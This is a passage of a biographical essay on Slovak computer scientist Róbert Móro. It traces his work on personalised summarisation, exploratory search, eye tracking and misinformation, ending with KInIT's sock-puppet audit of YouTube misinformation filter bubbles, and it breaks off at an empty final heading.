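# Róbert Móro: a professional biography

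## Studies in Bratislava: personalised summaries and exploratory search, to 2017

Róbert Móro is a Slovak computer scientist at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava. He began by building software that adapts to the person using it, and later he and colleagues tested whether such software leads people towards false claims. According to his KInIT staff profile, *Róbert Móro*, he has co-authored more than 50 papers. Some list him as Robert Moro, without accents.

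### The faculty and the PeWe group

Móro studied at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, in its Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies (FIIT STU), where he completed a master's degree in software engineering in 2012 and a doctorate in 2017. Mária Bieliková, a professor at the faculty who later headed KInIT, supervised both theses. She also led Móro's research group, PeWe (Personalized Web). FIIT STU's 2016 list of full-time doctoral students, *Zoznam študentov dennej formy doktorandského štúdia*, shows her as supervisor to nine of the 24 people in his programme.

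Much of the group's work depended on user modelling, which means using people's behaviour to estimate what they know, want or are likely to do. For example, a learning system might infer which concepts a student has grasped from the exercises they get right. Personalisation means changing what the system shows based on this estimate, perhaps by offering a harder exercise. The estimate can be wrong, since a student may answer correctly by luck or leave a page open without reading it.

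### The master's thesis: summaries for a particular reader

Móro worked on summarisers that pick sentences out of a text rather than writing new ones. Conventional summarisers of this kind pick the same sentences for every reader. In his master's thesis, *Personalized Text Summarization*, Móro asked what information about a reader could usefully change that choice, and how to combine several sources of such information.

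His method extends latent semantic analysis, a technique for finding terms that tend to occur together. It has four steps:

1. Pre-processing breaks the text into sentences and terms.
2. The program builds a matrix with a row for each term and a column for each sentence. Each cell holds a weight, which expresses how much that term matters in that sentence.
3. Singular value decomposition factors the matrix A into three others, A = UΣVᵀ. Roughly, U describes groups of terms that go together (the "topics" of the text), Σ gives the strength of each topic, and Vᵀ gives the degree to which each sentence expresses each topic.
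4. The program selects sentences that best express the strong topics.

Only the second step is personalised. Steps three and four are the same for every reader, but they use the weights, so changing the weights can change which sentences the summary includes.

The usual way to set the weights is tf-idf, which favours a term that is frequent in one document and rare in others. Móro replaced it with a sum over several "raters", each of which scores a term on one criterion:

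w(t) = α₁R₁(t) + α₂R₂(t) + … + αₙRₙ(t)

Here R₁(t) is the first rater's score for term t, and the coefficient α₁ sets how much this rater counts. Among the generic raters, one scores a term by its frequency, another by its location in the text, and a third gives weight only to terms on a list of concepts relevant to the document's subject. Of the two personal raters, the knowledge rater uses the system's estimate of what the student knows, and the annotations rater uses the student's own highlights and those popular among other readers.

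To illustrate the effect of a highlight, suppose a student in a programming course is reading a text on list processing. The frequency and domain raters each have a coefficient of 1, and the annotations rater has a coefficient of 0.5.

| Term | Frequency | Domain | Annotations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "list" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| "accumulator", before the highlight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
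| "accumulator", after the highlight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |

Before the highlight, "list" has more weight than "accumulator", which favours sentences about lists. The highlight reverses that order, so a sentence explaining accumulators is more likely to enter this student's summary.

Móro intended the summaries for revision. Students returning to a course need to know which texts to go over as well as what is in them, so he also proposed a way to choose the texts. Under his proposal, students should revise only the concepts for which the system's estimate of their knowledge changed during a session. If the estimate rose, the student has just learned the concept and should revise it before moving on. If it fell, the student has either forgotten the concept or never knew it as well as the system had estimated.

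### Testing the summaries in ALEF

Móro tested the method in ALEF (Adaptive Learning Framework), a web-based learning system from the same faculty. He was on the team behind it and had already written a 2011 paper on adaptive web-based learning with four others, including Ivan Srba, who co-authored much of his later work. According to *Annual Report 2017* (Bieliková, Čičák and colleagues, 2018), 1,500 students had used ALEF by then.

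Two experiments, run in courses on functional and logic programming and on software engineering, involved 75 students in total. The students rated summaries of course texts and answered follow-up questions about whether the chosen sentences were representative and whether the summary was readable, suitable for revision and the right length for the original. A control group of five to seven experts saw two versions of each summary in random order and decided which was better, or that the two were equal. The experiments covered 303 texts and produced 2,242 ratings, 479 answers to follow-up questions and 385 expert comparisons.

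The first experiment compared generic summaries with ones that used the domain-terms rater. In *Personalized Text Summarization Based on Important Terms Identification*, Móro and Bieliková (2012) reported a mean rating of 3.79 for the summaries that used the rater (135 ratings) and 3.54 for the generic ones (143 ratings). If the ratings are treated as independent, the reported variances put the difference at about 1.75 standard errors, a little short of the 1.96 that a conventional two-sided test requires. The ratings were not independent, however, because students rated several summaries each. The second experiment compared generic summaries with ones that used annotations. Móro and Bieliková concluded that both additions led to better summaries than the generic baseline. Móro is more careful in the thesis project's own account, where he writes that the results "suggest" domain terms and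 annotations can help in selecting representative sentences.

The more cautious reading seems right, and the experiments seem to have tested personalisation only in part. The domain-terms rater is generic and treats every student alike, so the first experiment mostly showed that using a course's vocabulary may help a summariser. The annotations experiment came closer to testing personalisation, though popular highlights are not personal. Neither comparison isolated the knowledge rater, which depends most heavily on a model of the individual student. Students and experts also judged only whether a summary looked suitable for revision, not whether students who revised with it remembered more. Móro and Bieliková left it to future work to set the coefficients automatically, for instance according to how reliable each rater's source of information was.

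### The doctorate: searching without knowing what to ask for

A summary helps readers once they have found a document. For his doctorate, Móro turned to the problem of finding the right documents in an unfamiliar field.

Móro's doctorate was in the field of Information Systems. FIIT STU listed him in 2016 under the doctoral programme Intelligent Information Systems, in that field, and Bieliková and colleagues give the same field for the thesis he defended in 2017. Some accounts give the field as Intelligent Software Systems, but that was a master's programme the faculty started in 2017.

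Móro was interested in what he called the researcher novice, such as a master's or doctoral student who has to learn a new subject. Keyword search works well for people who want a fact and know how to ask for it, but a novice's need is vague at first. Someone new to recommender systems, for example, may never have heard of "collaborative filtering", one of the field's main techniques, and so will not search for it. Even with a decent first query, the novice gets a plain list of results and has to work out alone which to open and what to search for next. Exploratory search is open-ended searching of this kind, in which people try to learn about a subject over many queries and often several sessions.

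In an earlier dissertation at the faculty, *Exploratory Search in the Adaptive Social Semantic Web*, Tvarožek had worked on a browser that let ordinary users explore the Semantic Web (web data with machine-readable meaning). In *Navigation Leads for Exploratory Search and Navigation in Digital Libraries*, Móro concentrated on collections of research articles and on the wording of queries. He argued that a search system should let people begin with a poor query and then give them cues for improving it, rather than force them to spell out their needs at the start.

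Moro's cues were navigation leads, which he and Bielikova define in *Navigation Leads Selection Considering Navigational Value of Keywords*, a two-page paper from 2015, as important terms that a program extracts automatically from the documents in a collection. The leads appear inside a paper's abstract or just underneath it. When the user selects one, the system shows only the documents related to that term. A novice can therefore recognise a promising term while reading, without having to come up with it. Moro and Bielikova contrasted this with a tag cloud, a block of terms that sits apart from the text and makes users divide their attention between the two.

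### Finding candidate leads and choosing among them

Most terms in a paper would make poor leads, so the method first has to find good candidates and then choose which to show.

For the first task Móro, working with M. Vangel and Bieliková, used the references between research papers, a resource that ordinary web pages mostly lack. A citation links two papers directly, and a co-citation links two papers that a third paper cites. Terms from these linked papers can describe a paper's subject even where the paper uses other words or mentions the subject only in passing. Using all the links would add a lot of irrelevant material, so the method applies rules to select some of them. Móro reports that the selected citations and co-citations yielded more precise keywords than tf-idf did, as well as keywords that the program would otherwise have missed.

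For the second task, relevance to the paper is not enough. A term may describe one paper perfectly and lead nowhere, because no other paper uses it. Another may be so broad that selecting it barely narrows the collection. Moro and Bielikova therefore multiplied two quantities:

R(t, d) = R_D(t, d) × NV(t, d)

R_D is the relevance of term t to document d, which any keyword method can supply. NV is the term's navigational value, which concerns the part of the collection that the user would reach by following it. To estimate NV, they grouped the documents with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over terms. The navigational value then adds up, over all the topics c that the document belongs to:

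NV(t, d) = Σ P(c|d) × P(t|c) × S(c) × R_U(c)

P(c|d) is the share of topic c in the document and P(t|c) is the probability of the term within that topic. S(c) penalises topics that contain too many or too few documents. R_U(c) is the relevance of the topic's documents to the user's current query.

As another invented example, suppose a paper is 80% about recommender systems and 20% about the Semantic Web, and that S and R_U equal 1 for both topics. "Collaborative filtering" has a probability of 0.05 in the first topic and zero in the second, so its navigational value is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. "Ontology" has a probability of zero in the first and 0.05 in the second, so it scores 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The formula favours terms from the paper's main subject but still gives terms from the side topic a score, in keeping with Moro and Bielikova's aim of letting readers both go deeper into a subject and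 explore related ones.

The 2015 paper tested only the grouping, and left the question of whether the leads helped anyone to later experiments. Using a collection of more than 50,000 research papers, Moro and Bielikova compared terms from four sources: abstracts, full texts, authors' keywords and readers' tags. They scored each source by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts documents it has not seen. Full texts did best and readers' tags came second, while authors' keywords did so badly that their values would not fit on the chart. Since a good perplexity score does not guarantee topics that make sense to people, Moro and Bielikova also looked at the topics themselves. Those from abstracts were full of words like "system" and "user", which are uninformative in computer science. Full texts and tags together gave more sensible groupings, with "recommender system" next to "collaborative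 filtering". This suggested that topics could represent regions of a collection.

### Annota, the test platform

Those experiments needed people who were actually looking for papers, and a record of what they did. Both came from Annota, a bookmarking service that Móro developed with Michal Holub, Jakub Ševcech, Martin Lipták and Bieliková. *Annota* (Holub, Moro and colleagues, 2014) describes a browser plugin and a website. Researchers could use the plugin to bookmark a paper, highlight passages, attach notes and share the result with a group. Supervisors could use it to recommend reading to a student and follow the student's progress. The plugin also sent the server the pages that users visited in large digital libraries such as the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore. The server extracted the papers' details from these pages and used the visits to infer each person's interests.

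Annota kept its user model as a graph. One layer linked papers to terms, with each link weighted by the term's relevance to the paper. A second layer linked users to terms. Every action, such as creating a folder or typing a query, added to the graph. To estimate a user's interest in a term, the system combined the weights along the paths between them into a single value. The graph could hold two versions of the estimate at once, which let the researchers compare them.

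Móro counted developing Annota as a large part of his doctoral work. The thesis project added A/B testing, in which different groups of users see different versions of a system. The researchers could take users' activity into account when forming the groups, so that the most active users did not all end up in one group.

By late 2014 Annota had 198 users, who had bookmarked 8,400 documents and shared them in more than 110 groups. The dataset covered over 50,000 papers, 230,000 authors and 140,000 author-supplied keywords. The papers were ones that Annota's users had come across, so the collection reflected the interests of one community in computer science. Holub and colleagues saw this as an advantage for recommending papers to newcomers in that community. However, results from Annota may not carry over to a complete digital library, where far more of the material is irrelevant to any given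 user.

### Did the leads help?

Móro evaluated two ways of selecting leads, one with people and one without.

The first used navigation history, the record of where users had gone before. In 2013, S. Molnár, Móro and Bieliková had applied a related idea, building a cloud of important terms that took account of which terms people had used on the way to a topic. The reasoning is that newcomers can benefit from the routes of people who already know the area. In a quantitative user study for the thesis, people selected leads drawn from navigation history more often than other terms. Móro took this as a sign that the leads were valuable to them. It is decent evidence that the terms looked useful when people chose them, but weaker evidence on whether following them helped people understand the field better.

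The second used corpus relevance, which is a term's navigational value measured by what it gives access to in the collection as a whole. Móro tested it in a synthetic experiment that simulated navigation through the collection instead of observing people. Taking corpus relevance into account improved coverage, meaning how many of the relevant documents in a domain the search reaches.

Moro and Bielikova (2020) later treated this part of the work more fully in a journal article with the same title as the thesis, *Navigation Leads for Exploratory Search and Navigation in Digital Libraries*. They evaluated the selection method offline on Annota data and found that searches covered significantly more relevant documents when leads were selected partly by corpus relevance. Their combined measure, which joins a lead's relevance to the document with its relevance to the corpus, also outperformed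 a simpler rule that ranks terms by their frequency in the collection. I think the second comparison is more informative, as it would be for any such method, because frequency is easy to compute and a more complicated formula is worth using only if it performs better.

Móro wrote that better coverage "can lead to" a better understanding of a domain. This is plausible, but a simulation cannot test it because simulated searchers do not understand what they find. Real searchers may also reach many relevant papers and take in few of them.

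Móro acknowledged that this kind of system is hard to evaluate, and called evaluation an open research problem. Exploratory search often stretches over many sessions, but few studies follow people over long periods as they use a search system naturally. User studies take a lot of time and need many participants. Standard datasets are also scarce, which makes results difficult to reproduce. Many document collections exist, but few include enough information about what a person was trying to do to show which documents were relevant.

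Annota was his partial answer. The team collected data over four years, and Móro decided to publish a dataset with users' queries and bookmarks alongside the papers, so that others could treat a bookmark as an imperfect sign that the document was relevant. It is imperfect because people bookmark some documents they never read and don't bookmark everything they do read. He also expected researchers to use artificial navigation more in future evaluations, because it needs no participants.

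## Eye tracking, teaching and the first work on misinformation, 2015 to 2020

Annota recorded page visits and bookmarks, which were only rough signs of what people had read. An eye tracker measures reading more directly by recording where on a screen a person looks and for how long. Móro was presenting work with eye tracking by 2015, two years before he completed his doctorate.

### What an eye tracker records

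When people read, their eyes stop for a fraction of a second, jump ahead and stop again. Iskra and Gabrijelčič Tomc (2016) call the pauses fixations, the quick movements between them saccades, and a series of both a scanpath. Readers take in almost all of the text during fixations.

The tracker delivers only a stream of screen positions, so software has to find the fixations in it. One common method uses speed. If the direction of gaze changes by an angle θ between two measurements, and the time between them is Δt, the eye has moved at a speed of

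v = θ / Δt

The software classifies eye movement below a threshold speed as part of a fixation, when the eye is resting, and faster movement as part of a saccade, when the eye jumps. Suppose the threshold is 30 degrees per second and the tracker takes 60 measurements a second. A shift of 0.1 degrees between two measurements is a speed of 6 degrees per second, which counts as part of a fixation, while a shift of 3 degrees is 180 degrees per second, which counts as part of a saccade.

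Researchers then mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a menu, an advertisement or a paragraph. For each area, they can count the fixations, add up their durations or measure how long the person took to first look there.

A student whose eyes never landed on a recommendation almost certainly did not read it. A long look is harder to interpret, because people look longer at things that interest them and at things they don't understand. A reader who goes back to an earlier sentence may be confused or just careful. Gaze data is therefore most informative alongside another measure, such as answers to comprehension questions.

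### The User Experience and Interaction Research Center

At the Slovak University of Technology, Móro worked in the User Experience and Interaction Research Center (UXI), which Bieliková directed. According to FIIT STU, the center's laboratory also had instruments for recording facial emotions, brain activity, skin conductance and breathing.

The center was unusual in having a classroom of eye trackers. In *Eye-Tracking en Masse* (2018), Bielikova, Konopka and colleagues described the room and published the software that ran it. Móro was the fourth of seven authors. The room had 20 computers, each with a webcam and a tracker that took 60 measurements a second. In a conventional laboratory, a moderator looks after one participant at a time, so 40 half-hour sessions take 20 hours, compared with one hour in a room with 20 stations.

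Commercial eye-tracking software catered mainly for single participants, so the team wrote its own system, Group Studies. An experiment in it runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes a timeline in a text file, listing the instructions, tasks and questionnaires in order.
2. A server sends the timeline to the computers in the room.
3. Each participant calibrates the tracker by looking at a series of points, nine by default, so that the software can relate the position of their eyes to places on the screen.
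4. The computer runs the session and records gaze, mouse movements, keystrokes and the screen. It can do this without the server, so a network failure does not ruin the session.
5. At the end, the computer uploads its recordings to the server.

Other programs can connect to the system during a session to read the gaze data as it arrives or add a step to the timeline, so an experiment can adapt to what the participant is looking at.

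Bielikova and colleagues also described the drawbacks of testing people in groups. A moderator has less control over each participant, which may lower the quality of the data, and participants can disturb each other. Studies that ask people to think aloud are impractical in a full room. The mere presence of others may also affect some measurements, and better software cannot fix this.

As an example, they described an experiment in which 33 participants read fragments of program code and answered questions about them. It took only two recording sessions, both during seminars of an introductory programming course. Others had used the room to study students' attention during a lecture and deception in questionnaires. Móro also co-authored a 2016 paper on removing the effect of screen brightness from measurements of pupil size, which can vary with mental effort but also reacts to light.

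### Areas of interest that move

Participants in the programming experiment could scroll through the code, so the same spot on the screen showed different lines at different times. Móro had already worked on this kind of problem for web pages. *Abstracts of the 18th European Conference on Eye Movements* (Ansorge, Ditye and colleagues, 2015) includes two posters that he co-authored, one of them on this problem with Jakub Daraz and Bieliková.

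In most analysis tools at the time, researchers marked areas of interest by drawing polygons on a fixed image of the page. When the content changed, the polygons no longer matched the page. If a banner loaded late and pushed an article down, the article's polygon stayed where it was, and the software counted looks at the banner as looks at the article.

Móro, Daraz and Bieliková instead attached the areas to the elements of the page. Their browser extension lets the researcher click on an element and stores its XPath, a kind of address within the page's code. The researcher can broaden the address to cover a whole class of elements, such as every advertisement. During the experiment, the extension identifies the element the person is looking at and checks whether its address belongs to one of the chosen areas. It adds a margin around each area because eye trackers are not perfectly accurate.

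This also lets researchers add up the looks at all the advertisements on a website, even if they appear in a different place on every page. The poster has no user study, so it doesn't show how often the extension picked the right element. Small elements close together would be the hardest to tell apart, since the extra space around one may overlap its neighbour.

### A textbook that responds to gaze

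The second poster in Ansorge and colleagues, by Bieliková, Móro, Jakub Šimko and Jozef Tvarožek, is about ALEF, the learning system in which Móro had tested his summaries. Students could read, do exercises and interact with others in ALEF. The team had found it hard to follow all this from clicks and mouse movements alone, so they connected ALEF to the eye trackers in the classroom.

They had several uses in mind. If a student ignored a recommendation, the system could try to find out why. Click data doesn't show whether the student rejected the recommendation or never noticed it, although the first case may call for a better recommendation and the second for a more visible one. The system could also adapt to patterns in a student's gaze. Finally, it could combine many students' reading patterns to find passages that caused trouble and recommend that the authors improve them.

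In 2015 the team was testing only the last of these. It is also the least risky, because an author can check a passage before changing it, while a system that adapts automatically relies on an unchecked guess. The poster does not report whether students learned more.

### Measuring how well people search a screen

If a participant in a website test takes ten seconds to find the shopping basket, the page may be badly designed or the participant may be a slow searcher. In *Evaluation of User Experience by Eye Tracking*, a 2016 bachelor's project supervised by Bieliková, Dragúňová proposed measuring each person's search ability first and then allowing for it when judging the website. Dragúňová, Móro and Bieliková published a paper on the same problem in 2017, *Measuring Visual Search Ability on the Web*.

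For the bachelor's project, Dragúňová tested 65 people and discarded 20 incomplete recordings, leaving 45. The participants did a standard visual search task, a search for web icons, and a search for elements on several websites. Dragúňová scored them by reaction time and by the number of fixations they made before ending the search. On each measure, the participants fell into best, medium and worst groups.

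Dragúňová compared the fixation counts from the icon task with those from the websites, and 25 of the 45 participants (55.56%) were in the same group both times. Random sorting into three equal groups would match about 15 people, so the icon task seems to capture something that carries over to real websites. However, 20 people changed groups, which is too many for correcting an individual's results with any confidence. There were also several pairs of tasks and scores to compare, and if this pair stood out for its high agreement, the true link is probably weaker.

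### Teaching and student theses

Móro was an assistant professor at the university from 2017 to 2020 and taught Intelligent Data Analysis. According to KInIT, 21 bachelor's and 16 master's students have defended theses under his supervision.

Students on the eye-tracking course could also use the eye-tracking classroom to run studies for their own bachelor's, master's and doctoral projects, according to *Eye tracking classroom expands horizons*, a promotional article by Tobii, the company that supplied the trackers. One of Móro's bachelor's students, Tomáš Matlovič, wrote a thesis on a mind-controlled application. The thesis led to a 2016 paper, with Móro as third author, on detecting emotions from facial expressions and from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

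Three of the master's theses he supervised illustrate how his subjects changed. Martin Mokrý defended one in 2018 on identifying web users' skill from patterns in their gaze. Vladimír Kuchár's, in 2019, was about automatically detecting whether someone has understood a text. Andrej Hucko's, in 2020, was about explainable fake news detection. A detector is explainable if it gives reasons for its verdict that a person can check, for instance by pointing to the phrases that made an article look false.

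### Misinformation, Ivan Srba and Monant

Misinformation is false or inaccurate information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that is meant to deceive. Someone who makes up a cancer cure to sell pills is producing disinformation, while a patient who believes in the cure and recommends it to friends is spreading misinformation but not disinformation. People often use "fake news" for false stories that look like news articles.

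Móro's main collaborator on the subject was Ivan Srba, with whom he had written the 2011 paper on adaptive learning. Srba studied at FIIT STU and later worked at KInIT. In a profile for the ESET Science Award, a Slovak prize for which he was a finalist, Srba says he worked on question-and-answer websites for learners as a student. He noticed that some students used them to get answers to questions they were supposed to explore themselves. This "launched my interest in anti-social behaviour online", he says, and he then moved on to disinformation. Móro's reasons for taking up the subject may have been different.

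*Monant* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2019), presented at a workshop on reducing people's exposure to misinformation, describes a platform for monitoring, detecting and mitigating antisocial behaviour. Móro was the second of seven authors, who also included Šimko and Bieliková.

Monant gathers material from news sites, blogs, fact-checking portals and social media. KInIT's *Monant*, a later description of the platform, lists three kinds of program used for this. Crawlers search websites for pages. Parsers extract the useful parts of a page, such as the headline, author and text, and leave out the menus and advertisements. API adapters request data through the official interfaces that some services provide for other software. Monant runs these programs on a schedule, so the collection keeps growing, and makes the results available to researchers' own tools.

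Suppose a blog publishes an article claiming that a herb cures diabetes, and a fact-checking portal rejects the claim a week later. Monant can collect both, and a researcher who matches them has an article known to contain a false claim, which can help train detection software. The researcher has to check whether each article that mentions the herb repeats the claim or debunks it. Most articles are never fact-checked, so examples obtained this way over-represent the claims that fact-checkers choose to examine.

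The 2019 plan went beyond collection to detection and mitigation, whereas KInIT's later description presents Monant mainly as a platform for collecting data.

### How people read and judge fake news

A project on how people read false stories combined Móro's work on eye tracking and misinformation. In *Fake News Reading on Social Media*, on which Móro was the fifth of six authors, Simko, Hanakova and colleagues attributed the limited success of automatic detection mostly to the complexity of news and its context and to a lack of properly annotated data. They suggested that detection software might improve by imitating how people detect false stories.

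Šimko, Matúš Tomlein, Móro and Bieliková published a fuller account in 2021, *A study of fake news reading and annotating in social media context*. They used eye tracking to record 44 lay participants, who first read casually through a social media feed of posts with news articles, some of them fake. In a second run, the participants had to decide whether the articles were true. Seven expert annotators of fake news took part in a smaller qualitative study with a similar set-up. KInIT's summary for general readers, *How do professionals view the veracity of articles on Facebook*, compares these experts with high school students, which suggests that the lay participants were in high school. The team also released the dataset for others to use.

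Putting the casual reading first was sensible, because people who know they will have to judge an article probably read it more suspiciously than they would in an ordinary feed. But by the second run, participants had already seen the articles. If they looked at a post differently when judging it, that could be because the task was new or because they recognised the post. The seven experts could reveal useful ways of checking a story, but they were too few to show how common each method is among professionals.

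Another group's experiment gives some support to the idea that gaze contains information about whether a story is true. In *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking* (2020), 55 people read 108 headlines and looked significantly longer at the true ones than at the false ones. The researchers also trained a model to tell true headlines from false using only eye-tracking data, and found that data from 25 people reading three to six headlines was enough.

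That is still a long way from a practical detector. Every new batch of headlines would need a group of readers with eye trackers, and false stories could spread widely before the readers finished. Readers may have looked longer at the true headlines because they sensed that others were false and moved on, or because the true headlines differed in some other way, such as containing more detail.

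## The move to KInIT and the audit of YouTube, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Móro's last year as an assistant professor, a dispute over the leadership of FIIT STU led many of its academic staff to leave. On 9 January the new dean, Ivan Kotuliak, dismissed his predecessor, Bieliková. According to The Slovak Spectator's *Former dean who was fired*, Kotuliak cited anonymous reports of suspected tax problems under her leadership, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition supporting her within 24 hours. McCormick, in *A faculty in crisis at the Slovak University of Technology*, quotes Bieliková as saying that she "was not aware of any malpractice" that she could have affected as dean. Kotuliak later offered to take her back, but she declined and told a news agency that the faculty had "a problem with democracy".

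On 23 June a group of academic staff told students in an open letter that they were leaving. The Slovak Spectator's *Academic staff to leave FIIT STU over its dean's actions* (2020) gives their number as 26, while Botiková's *Top IT faculty in staff crisis* gives 25. A week later, the faculty's management listed 15 full-time staff who were going, six of them because the dean would not renew their contracts, as well as four people with small part-time jobs and two on parental leave (FIIT STU, 2020). Its press release said another four had changed their minds and stayed. The signatories wrote that they could not keep their moral integrity under the conditions at the faculty. Kotuliak replied that its problems went back many years and that someone was now trying to blame them on him. None of these accounts mentions Móro, so they don't show why he left.

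Bieliková and several colleagues founded KInIT the same year, and she became its director. KInIT's *About us* describes it as an independent, non-profit research institute, the first of its kind in Slovakia. Five companies provided its initial funding: the biometrics firm Innovatrics, the security firm ESET, Tatra banka, Seesame and Softec. According to Innovatrics' *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*, the institute is named after Johann Wolfgang Kempelen, an inventor born in Bratislava in 1734 who built an early talking machine. KInIT began with 28 people and five years later reported more than 120, with two thirds of its revenue coming from grants and applied work.

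Móro joined KInIT in 2020. Srba, Šimko and Bieliková, with whom he had already written about misinformation, worked there too. Within a year they were testing whether YouTube led its users towards conspiracy theories.

### Filter bubbles and sock puppets

The writer Eli Pariser described the filter bubble in 2011. When a website personalises what people see, it may show them more and more of what they already like or believe, and they may not notice what is missing. A football fan whose home page fills up with football is in a harmless filter bubble. In a misinformation filter bubble, the personalised results increasingly support false claims. Móro and his co-authors measured how deep a user was in such a bubble by the share of content that supported false claims.

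This is hard to study by watching real people. If someone sees a lot of conspiracy videos, the algorithm may have promoted them, or the person may have looked for them. In a sock puppet audit, researchers instead program bots to act as users, have them all follow the same script, and record what the platform shows them. Because bots have no beliefs to confirm, any change in the results must come from the platform, the available videos or chance.

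Earlier audits had found that watching misinformation on YouTube brought more of it. None had tested what it takes to get out again.

### The experiment

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) did both. Móro was the fifth of ten authors. The paper won the Best Paper Award at RecSys 2021, a conference on recommender systems.

The team chose five conspiracy theories: that the US authorities knew about or staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, that NASA faked the moon landing, that aircraft leave trails of dangerous chemicals on purpose ("chemtrails"), that the Earth is flat, and that vaccines cause illnesses such as autism.

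Each bot worked on one theory. It logged in to a YouTube account with no viewing history, saved the home page and ran five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy", to record a starting point. It then watched 40 popular videos promoting the theory, for up to 30 minutes each, followed by 40 videos debunking it. After every video, the bot saved the recommendations next to it and went back to save the home page. After every second video it repeated the searches. It waited 20 minutes after each search, since earlier studies had found that one search can influence the next for about 11 minutes. Finally, it deleted the account's history.

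The team ran this ten times for each theory in March 2021. They needed to repeat it because YouTube's recommendations vary even between bots with identical settings, which got only about 70% of the same videos in a trial. All the bots connected from Virginia, had the same date of birth and did not state a gender, so location, age and gender could not explain a difference between them.

The 50 runs included 3,951 viewings and 10,075 searches, and returned 17,405 different videos. Five annotators labelled 2,914 of these by hand. They covered all the search results, but only the recommendations from the beginning of a run and the end of each phase. Of the labelled videos, 244 promoted misinformation.

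### What happened to the recommendations

Each label became a number: 1 for a video that promotes misinformation, 0 for a neutral or unrelated one and −1 for one that debunks or mocks it. The normalised score of a list of n videos is the average of these numbers:

NS = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A list of nothing but promoting videos scores 1, and a list of nothing but debunking videos scores −1.

At the start of the 9/11 runs, 14% of the recommended videos promoted misinformation, 83% were neutral and about 3% debunked it. The score, which is the promoting share minus the debunking share, was therefore 0.11, or 0.10 in the paper, which used unrounded figures. After the bots watched 40 promoting videos, the promoting share was 43% and the debunking share about 1%, so the score rose to 0.42. After they watched 40 debunking videos, the promoting share fell to 13% and the score to 0.07. The bots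 had entered a bubble and left it, but their recommendations still promoted misinformation about as often as at the start.

The other topics followed different paths:

| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat Earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
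| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

The promoting videos made the recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines. On the moon landing the score improved, though not significantly, so there was no filter bubble to burst. The debunking videos significantly improved the recommendations on the other four topics. For 9/11 the improvement came from promoting videos disappearing from the recommendations, while on the other topics it came mostly from debunking videos being added. In the flat Earth runs, the debunking share rose from 16% to 48%. The score alone does not show this difference, because a list that is half promoting and half debunking scores 0, as does a list of videos that do neither.

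For search results, the team used a score that gives more weight to higher positions. In a list of three results, a promoting video has a weight of 3/6 at the top, 2/6 in the middle and 1/6 at the bottom. No bubble formed in the search results. The mean score improved slightly from −0.39 to −0.42 after the promoting videos, and then to −0.46 after the debunking ones.

All the bots watched debunking videos in the second half. Without a comparison group that switched to music or sport, the experiment cannot separate the effect of debunking from the effect of no longer watching conspiracy videos.

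### Had YouTube improved since 2019?

The audit also partly repeated one that Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra carried out in mid-2019. YouTube had since announced measures against conspiracy theories, so Tomlein and colleagues expected to find less misinformation, but they found no significant overall improvement. The mean score moved slightly toward more misinformation, from −0.46 to −0.42 for search results and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations.

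Two topics did change significantly. Recommendations about the moon landing improved from −0.08 to −0.32. Those about vaccines worsened from −0.28 to 0, as the debunking share fell from 29% to 9% and the promoting share rose from 1% to 8%.

The audit left open whether YouTube's measures had failed. The team suspected that most of the changes came from new videos rather than the algorithm. The pandemic had changed what people posted about vaccines, one flat Earth channel had become more active, and Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. The bots had also watched 40 videos promoting misinformation, compared with 20 in the 2019 audit. If a longer viewing history deepens a filter bubble, this difference could have hidden some improvement.

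### The journal version

*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro et al., 2023) reanalyses the same recordings. Móro was the second of its eleven authors. Nobody had hand-labelled the home pages or the recommendations from the middle of each phase, so the team adapted another group's classifier to label them and trained it on 2,622 labelled videos. The classifier uses a video's title, description, transcript and comments.

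The classifier correctly labelled 82% of test videos as promoting misinformation, debunking it or neutral. Labelling every video neutral would have been right 56% of the time. The classifier did less well on the videos that mattered most, identifying only 65% of those promoting misinformation and mistaking 17% of them for debunking videos. This is accurate enough to track an average over thousands of videos, but not to judge a single one. The team did not publish the predicted labels because a mistake could label someone's honest video as misinformation.

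With labels for the whole run, Srba and colleagues could check whether each video moved the score by about the same amount. They drew a straight line from the score at the start of a phase to the score at its end, and added up the gaps between this line and the actual scores. A sum near zero means the score changed at a roughly steady rate. When the score is falling, a large negative sum means most of the fall came early.

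For recommendations in the promoting phase, the sums were 0.55 for 9/11 and −1.63 for vaccines, the two topics that had changed significantly. In the debunking phase, they ranged from −3.3 to −11.5. On most topics, the score dropped suddenly after the first debunking video, both for recommendations next to the videos and for those on the home page. Only 9/11 changed more gradually.

Srba and colleagues took this as a sign that YouTube's recommendations depended strongly on what the user had just watched. That makes the burst bubble a little less impressive, because if one debunking video can change the recommendations at once, going back to conspiracy videos might quickly undo the change. The audit did not test this, as no bot went back to conspiracy videos. The 9/11 home page is another reason for caution. Its promoting share rose from 3% to 19% in the first phase, and 40 debunking videos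 reduced it only to 15%.

The journal paper also reports that search results improved significantly between the start and end of the experiment on only two of the five topics, down from four in the conference paper, although the average scores are the same in both.

### The case for independent audits

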